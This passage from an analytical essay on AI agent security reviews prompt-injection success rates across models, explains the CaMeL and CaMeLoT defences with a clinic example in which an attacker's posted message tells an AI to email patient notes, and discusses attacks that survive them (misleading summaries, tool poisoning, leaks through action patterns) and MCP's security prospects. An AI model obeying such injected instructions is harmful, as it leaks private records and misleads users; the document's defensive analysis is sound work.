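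*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack, repeated with small changes.

### How often attacks succeed

Attackers' success rates depend heavily on how many attempts they get. In the table, the results for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The rest come from Anthropic's July 2026 figures, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so only results from the same test are comparable.

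| Test | Model | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, strong attacks, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 |
| Graphical interface, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Coding, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
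| Same | Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% in 15 |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% in 15 |

In a July test by Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models, Muse Spark was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic. Anthropic published the comparison, so it had some stake in the result, but the gap is large.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than the larger Claude models on a Gray Swan test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) notes that it remained weak mainly when operating graphical interfaces, which were also the weak point of Opus 4.6.

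If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, so attempts are far from independent. This is probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed many times is likely to keep failing. But an attacker can also target many victims. If an attack works on 0.2% of agents and a criminal emails it to 100,000 of them, it takes over about 200.

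Companies also add protection around the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes two such layers, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded 3.7% of the time without these layers, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. That is a very good result, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish a rate of zero. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

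Competitions with human attackers are a harder test. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. They had to hijack the agent and hide this from its user, and they succeeded at least once against every model. Gray Swan ran the competition with AI companies and government institutes from the UK and the US, whose staff are among the co-authors of the paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). *FrontierBreach*, a test by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, also includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

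Earlier defences often did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists both special prompts and extra training among the methods with this weakness. The newest models have improved a great deal, even under adaptive testing, but unlike a parameterised query, none of them offers protection that holds for every input.

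*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, still puts prompt injection first for applications built on language models, although few incidents have been recorded so far. OWASP advises developers to design these applications on the assumption that attackers will get the model to follow their instructions.

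### CaMeL: putting the boundary outside the model

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, follows that advice. It lets untrusted text fool a model and limits what can happen next. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts, which build on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models:

- The planner is a model that sees the user's request but none of the text that tools return. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
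- The reader is a model that extracts information from untrusted text. It cannot call tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary code that carries out the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
- The policies are short functions, also ordinary code, that examine each tool call and its labels and then allow or refuse it.

Suppose the clinic's receptionist types, "Find Dr Bell's email address in the front-desk channel and tell her the meeting is at 3pm." Adapted from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan might be:

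```python
messages = read_channel("front-desk")
address = ask_reader("Find Dr Bell's address",
                     messages, EmailAddress)
send_email(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Patients can post in this channel too, and an attacker has posted a message telling any AI model to email him the day's patient notes. The request then goes through the system like this:

1. The interpreter fetches the messages and labels them untrusted. The planner has already written the plan and never sees them.
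2. The interpreter passes the messages to the reader. The attacker's text may fool the reader completely, but the reader has no way to fetch notes or send email. It can only return an email address, so the worst it can do is return the attacker's address instead of Dr Bell's.
3. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from untrusted text.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. A strict policy refuses any recipient whose address came from untrusted text. The clinic could have the system show the receptionist the address and ask for approval.

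Separating the planner from the reader stops the attacker from adding a step to the plan, but without the labels he could still redirect the email. That would do little harm if the email gave only the time of a meeting, but it would matter if it contained test results. The labels also record who may read a value. If the notes are labelled as readable only by the treating staff, a policy can refuse to send them to anyone else, whichever model chose the recipient.

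The plan works roughly like an SQL query with a placeholder. It fixes the structure of the task before the untrusted text arrives, and the text supplies only values. In the GitHub case, the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, so the plan would have been to fetch them, have the reader summarise them, and show the summary. It would have had no step for opening private repositories or creating a pull request, and nothing written in an issue could have added one.

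### What CaMeL costs

Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks, such as handling email, while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks and completed tasks about as well as before. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a reduction of about one-twelfth.

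CaMeL suits tasks that can be planned from the request alone. It has trouble when a doctor asks the agent to order whatever tests a specialist's letter recommends, because the planner cannot read the letter. Graphical interfaces pose the same problem, because the next click usually depends on what is on the screen. They are also where injected instructions have worked best.

Somebody also has to write the policies. The strict policy in the example would block even Dr Bell's real address if it came from the channel, so the receptionist would have to approve it. If approval requests are too frequent, people will probably stop reading them, as many did with GitHub's tool server. The clinic could avoid most of these requests by maintaining its own list of staff addresses.

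*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also criticises the choice of Python for the plans. Python programs can change the type of a variable as they run, jump elsewhere when an error occurs, and inspect their own workings. These features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

### Checking a whole plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies to each tool call separately, at the moment of the call. An agent may therefore do a lot of work before a policy blocks the last step. Rules about the task as a whole, such as one requiring the agent to close every support ticket it opens, are also awkward to write.

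CaMeLoT, the 2026 extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before the interpreter calls any tool. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between them. A program called a model checker then tests the map against rules written in temporal logic. A rule for the clinic could be

AG(send_notes ⇒ doctor_approved),

where AG means "at every point on every path". It requires that whenever the agent sends notes, a doctor has already approved. If some path through the plan breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the problem to the planner in plain language, and the planner tries again until its plan passes or it runs out of attempts.

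The map also records where each value comes from. A value calculated from several others gets the label of the least trusted one, so an address that the reader extracted stays untrusted however the plan processes it. Because the number of times a loop will repeat is not known in advance, CaMeLoT assumes that it may stop or continue after each round. CaMeLoT can therefore reject a safe plan, but it will not miss a violation that appears only after a certain number of rounds.

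Nikolaou and colleagues tried the method on rules based on AgentDojo and on security analysts' work, and found it could check a broad range of rules in advance. It cannot check facts that become known only when the plan runs, such as who is allowed to read a particular file, so CaMeL's own policies still have to check those.

### What the agent still has to trust

*Operationalizing CaMeL* describes the design as treating the model as a black box. In terms of premise 2, this takes the model out of the trusted computing base for some security properties, such as that the agent's tools never send a patient's notes to anyone but the treating staff. If every tool that can send data has a suitable policy, this property depends on the interpreter, the policies, the labels and the tools. It does not depend on the reader, and it hardly depends on the planner, because the policies would also block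 a plan to send the notes elsewhere.

CaMeL meets the main conditions for leaving a layer untrusted, because its interpreter can detect every forbidden transfer and the models cannot reach the checking code. Ordinary confinement is cruder. A sandbox that lets the agent send email cannot distinguish an email containing a reminder from one containing a stolen record. But CaMeL does not hide the notes from the company that runs the model that reads them, so that company must be trusted with everything the model processes.

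The clinic still has to trust the models for properties that no policy covers. The planner might misunderstand a request and move the wrong patient's booking, even with no attacker involved. Several kinds of attack also remain possible.

False information in a permitted form is probably the most serious risk for a clinic. A comment on a booking could make the model that reads it leave an allergy out of its summary. The agent calls only the tools it should and no data goes where it shouldn't, so no policy is violated, but the doctor reads the summary and may prescribe the wrong drug. The model could also add a fake warning telling the doctor to ring the attacker's number.

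An attacker can influence choices that the plan leaves open. For example, if the plan gives urgent cases the first free slot, a patient can write a comment that makes the model reading it call a sore throat urgent. A comment might also confuse the model so badly that the task fails.

Tool poisoning is harder to defend against than injected comments, because the planner has to read the tools' descriptions to write a plan. CaMeL's threat model treats the user's request and the system's own prompts as trusted, so it does not cover a malicious tool description in those prompts or an attacker's text that a user pastes into the request. The policies would still block a forbidden transfer, but they cannot control what a malicious tool does with data it is allowed to receive.

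Finally, secrets can leak through the pattern of permitted actions, as the word ENIGMA did in Rushby's imaginary bureaucracy. Suppose a plan looks up one public web page for each diagnosis in a patient's notes. Whoever runs the website can learn the number of diagnoses by counting the visits, even if no request contains a word from the notes.

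## How far the history carries over to AI tools

Premise 5 is that AI tools will fare the same as older software. A modest version of this claim is true, because tool servers run on the same layers as other software. The rest is an argument from analogy that because MCP resembles the early internet in some ways, it will probably also stay insecure for decades.

### What has to be alike

An analogy like this is only as good as the causes that the two cases share. Both TCP/IP and MCP started without authentication, but that does not show that they will develop in the same way. Insecure internet protocols lasted for some combination of four reasons:

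- A great deal of software already depended on them.
- People who secured their own part gained little until others did the same.
- Nobody was in a position to refuse the insecure version.
- Old versions went on working after better ones existed.

If these causes are also present in AI tools, the history is a useful guide, although its outcomes varied. Web encryption became nearly universal, while signed routes were never used outside the laboratory. A handful of cases can suggest which conditions matter, but they are too few to estimate how likely each outcome is.

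### Growth and turnover

David Soria Parra, one of MCP's two creators, leads the project with Den Delimarsky. Their *Two Years of MCP Builders* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of the software development kits rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. That is a doubling about every four months. This growth points towards early lock-in, because more software comes to rely on MCP's present behaviour every month.

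But fast growth also keeps the installed base young. If the number of servers doubles every d months and nobody removes any, the share that is more than a year old is

2^(−12/d).

If no servers are retired, those more than a year old make up 12.5% of the total when the number of servers doubles every four months, and 71% when it doubles every two years. Safe defaults for new servers therefore matter most while growth is fast, and old servers become a larger part of the problem when growth slows.

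Growth in the number of MCP projects on GitHub may already be slowing. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) examined 33,319 of them and found that growth peaked in March 2026, four months before the latest specification. The official registry, however, appears to be growing quickly. *Same Name, Different Server* counted 21,643 servers there in August, and an online tracker, *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), gives 64,935 for mid-November. The two may not count the same thing, since the registry already held 72,606 records in August if each version of a server is counted separately.

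Many tool servers also disappear within days, as Padilla found, and these create no lock-in. The servers that last are probably the ones other people depend on.

### Who can refuse an insecure server

A few browser makers pushed websites towards encryption. The main AI applications also come from a few companies, which could refuse to connect them to insecure tool servers. This is one of the more hopeful differences from internet routing, where nobody had such power.

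Google has begun to use similar power as the owner of services that agents use. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that from 1 February 2027, agents must access Gmail, Google Docs and related services through Google's own MCP servers or its command-line program. Agents must identify themselves as agents, and users must confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email or changing who can see a file. Ordinary applications can keep using the older interfaces.

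The penalty for agents that keep using the older interfaces is mild. They will drop to the free usage limits even if their owners pay, according to Gerke in *Google zieht die Zügel an*. Google says more than 99% of active developers are currently within those limits, so the cap may affect few of them, although the new terms still require them to switch.

AI applications also have less information than browsers do. A browser can immediately detect whether a connection is encrypted. The patient's assistant can detect whether the clinic's tool server requires a login, but not whether the server then checks whose notes the caller may read. It also cannot distinguish an open server for medical records from one for weather forecasts unless it examines the tools.

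A company that reviews servers by hand can learn more about them, but Anthropic's directory lists about 950 servers, a small fraction of those in the registry. Companies can also build their own agents with the open kits, and then no outside application maker can block them.

### Who gains from an upgrade

A clinic that adds a login to its tool server protects its own patients' notes immediately, even if every other server stays open. In the adoption model, a lone adopter's benefit can exceed its cost, so adoption doesn't depend on reaching a tipping point. In this respect, logins are much more like HTTPS than DNSSEC or BGPsec.

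The July 2026 specification added a commercial reason to upgrade, because removing sessions makes large services simpler to run. Most of the companies quoted in the Model Context Protocol announcement praise this change and say little about authorization. Ozment and Schechter recommended bundling security changes with other benefits in this way. The clinic, however, runs a single copy of its server and would gain almost nothing from the removal of sessions.

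Part of the benefit of securing a server still goes to people other than its operator. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, explains that an agent may trust one server's output when it calls another. A criminal who takes over a weather server could therefore use it to make a patient's agent attack the clinic's server, even if the clinic's server is well defended. Dhamsania cites a Palo Alto Networks test in which attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time when five servers shared an agent. That rate would vary a great deal with the model, but whatever the rate, the weather server's operator has little reason to pay to prevent such attacks.

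### New specifications and old servers

MCP's developers published five specifications in 20 months. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announces a schedule of two releases a year, with the next on 30 March 2027. Proposals that are not ready will wait for a later release, and only critical fixes can go in during the final month. The maintainers of BGP and SMTP have never been able to change them nearly this fast.

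Old versions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) remain usable, however. Its deprecation policy removes features only from future specifications, and its versioning rules let clients and servers support several versions and use one they share. The deprecation policy does not specify how long the official software development kits must support each version. According to the policy, the project has no shared data on what people use.

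The web has the same difficulty with old versions. Many sites prefer TLS 1.3, the newest encryption standard, but some also accept versions that engineers have formally retired, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that this may allow downgrade attacks. HTTPS makes it hard for an attacker on the network to force two honest parties to use an old version of MCP. But a malicious server can claim to support only an old version, and a client that then follows that version's rules may skip newer checks.

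Frequent changes also give operators more work. Nwodo (2026), in *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It*, describes companies where nobody is responsible for the tools, tracks their versions or plans when to retire them. When staff add a better tool, they leave the old one in place, and agents keep calling both. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is consistent with the large number of abandoned servers that people still download.

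Repairs to a tool server can arrive without its owner doing anything. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server that ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages in five weeks, even though an administrator had set it to one fixed release. The program that launched it kept fetching newer packages. The security company Corelight reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installations of 23 also fetch newer packages, either at every launch or whenever someone installs or rebuilds the server.

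Security fixes and malicious code can both reach such a server within days. In June 2026 a worm spread through MCP-themed packages in Python's package registry and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants. Corelight froze the package versions on five servers, and they stayed the same through 457 launches, but someone now has to deliberately install every security fix on those servers.

The registry has a similar problem. *Same Name, Different Server* compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their descriptions or destinations under the same identifier. Of these, 370 had moved to a different host. Most of the changes were probably innocent, but the registry does not record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check whether a tool has started doing something new. Developers change these servers easily, so lock-in is not the difficulty here.

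### Agents that nobody is watching

Web security has often depended on a person noticing a warning, but an agent may make hundreds of calls while its user does something else. Google gave this as its reason for the new rule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*. The company said it had built the older interfaces "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". An agent's token shows that the patient once approved the agent, but not that the patient wanted this particular visit moved.

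It is also harder to find out afterwards who was responsible. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jason Keirstead of the security company Simbian said that a conventional automated account does the same thing every day, whereas an agent decides for itself which systems to use. With 100,000 employees' agents at work, he said, tracing identities becomes "a total disaster". A familiar kind of flaw can therefore do more damage, faster, than in a program someone operates by hand.

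### The language model

The adoption model describes who will use a secure version that already exists. Nobody has a language model that is secure against prompt injection for every input, so the history of HTTPS and DNSSEC is little help in predicting how that problem will end.

The comparison is more useful for the code around the model. An AI company that adopted a design such as CaMeL would protect its own users at once, without waiting for its competitors. It can also give all its users a more resistant model on the same day, which no one could ever do for the internet's routers. But designs like CaMeL make agents less useful for some tasks, so customers may prefer a rival product without the restrictions.

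### Three views of MCP's prospects

The NSA's comparison with early web protocols is one version of the view that the old pattern is repeating. Padilla compares MCP with early npm, the JavaScript package registry, which also grew quickly through packages by single authors, with little security review. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, lists six recurring kinds of flaw and blames them on the specification's lack of binding security requirements. That claim is too broad, because MCP's authorization rules bind anyone who supports authorization. But several of the flaws Syed lists fall outside those rules, including one that lets an outsider make a server fetch a web address inside its owner's private network.

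These researchers have good evidence about the servers that exist now. They have less evidence about whether things will stay that way.

In *MCP security isn't inevitable*, Jason Stanley thinks people can still avoid a bad outcome if they enforce controls before current habits become fixed. He compares MCP with two earlier standards. Early OAuth deployments often exposed tokens or checked return addresses loosely. Specialists then narrowed the permitted choices and wrote tests to check whether products followed them. UPnP, which lets devices on a home network find each other automatically, turned out worse. Its designers assumed the local network was safe, and manufacturers shipped it in huge numbers. Cautious operators eventually switched it off, but most people left it on.

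MCP also began on the user's own computer, so the second comparison is uncomfortable. Stanley argues that written advice does not change defaults. He wants security tests for servers, safe templates for developers to copy, and registries that require signed software and a list of each server's privileges. He regards Microsoft's planned Windows registry of tool servers as the clearest example of such a registry. Nwodo reports that a change to the MCP standard now needs a matching test before it becomes final. These tests show that software follows the protocol, but Stanley wants more than that, because a server can follow the protocol and still give callers too much access.

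The maintainers and their supporters think MCP is maturing unusually fast. Samuel Colvin, who helps maintain its Python components, told Olvera in 2025 that many servers added authentication late and that MCP's designers "could have been more deliberate" about it. But he found it odd to treat a two-month delay as a scandal when MCP was "moving unbelievably fast compared to most protocols".

The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that infrastructure providers and tool vendors announced support for the July 2026 specification within days, and some had working products. The foundation has overseen MCP since December 2025, so it has an interest in the protocol's success. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) list agent identity and security for large organisations among their next priorities.

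Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. The maintainers point to the specification and the large companies that follow it closely, while their critics point to the thousands of small servers that may not. In a November 2026 warning that is compatible with both views, Dhamsania praises the direction of the rules but doubts that servers from MCP's first year have kept up. Repeated scans over several years would help settle the disagreement, but the main studies so far cover a single moment or a few weeks.

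### Three possible courses

Different parts of MCP may develop differently, so logins could follow one of these courses while signatures follow another.

**Like web encryption.** The companies that make AI applications first warn about insecure servers and later refuse them, while security becomes cheap enough that small operators hardly notice it. Padilla points out that popular hosting platforms put a tool server on the public internet without requiring any authentication. A change of default there could do for logins what Let's Encrypt did for certificates. The signs would be:

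- The main AI applications warn users before connecting to a remote server that has no login, unless it offers only public information.
- Hosting platforms add a login to every tool server unless its owner declines.
- A repeat of the scan by Zhou and colleagues finds far fewer than 41% of servers open to anyone.
- The specification requires authorization servers to identify themselves, and applications reject those that do not.

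**Like signed domain names.** A sound protection exists, but the two sides wait for each other. Signed tool definitions are the likeliest candidate. A developer who signs them gains little until applications check the signatures, and an application that insisted on signatures today would have to reject almost everything. This course would look like this:

- The registry provides a place for signatures and tool definitions, but only a small share of developers use it.
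- Applications check a signature if there is one and accept the server if there is not.
- Use is high only where a company or registry automates the work or pays for it, as the Dutch registry did.

**Like email.** Large providers impose minimum rules, most operators meet them on paper, and filters around the protocol do much of the remaining work. Some of this has begun. Google screens agents' requests for prompt injection. According to Dhamsania, Microsoft and the NSA both favour a common checkpoint in front of a company's tool servers over relying on each server to protect itself. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies need several more layers of control beyond such a checkpoint. Further signs would be:

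- Most servers have a login, but tests keep finding careless settings, such as accepting any return address.
- Companies spend more on filters and checkpoints than on repairing servers.
- Small operators have trouble getting their tools or agents accepted by the large providers, even when they have done nothing wrong.

Counting the servers that have a login would not show whether AI tools are following the course of email or that of the web, because most servers would have one in either case. Researchers would also have to test what each login lets through, as Zhou and colleagues did with 119 servers.
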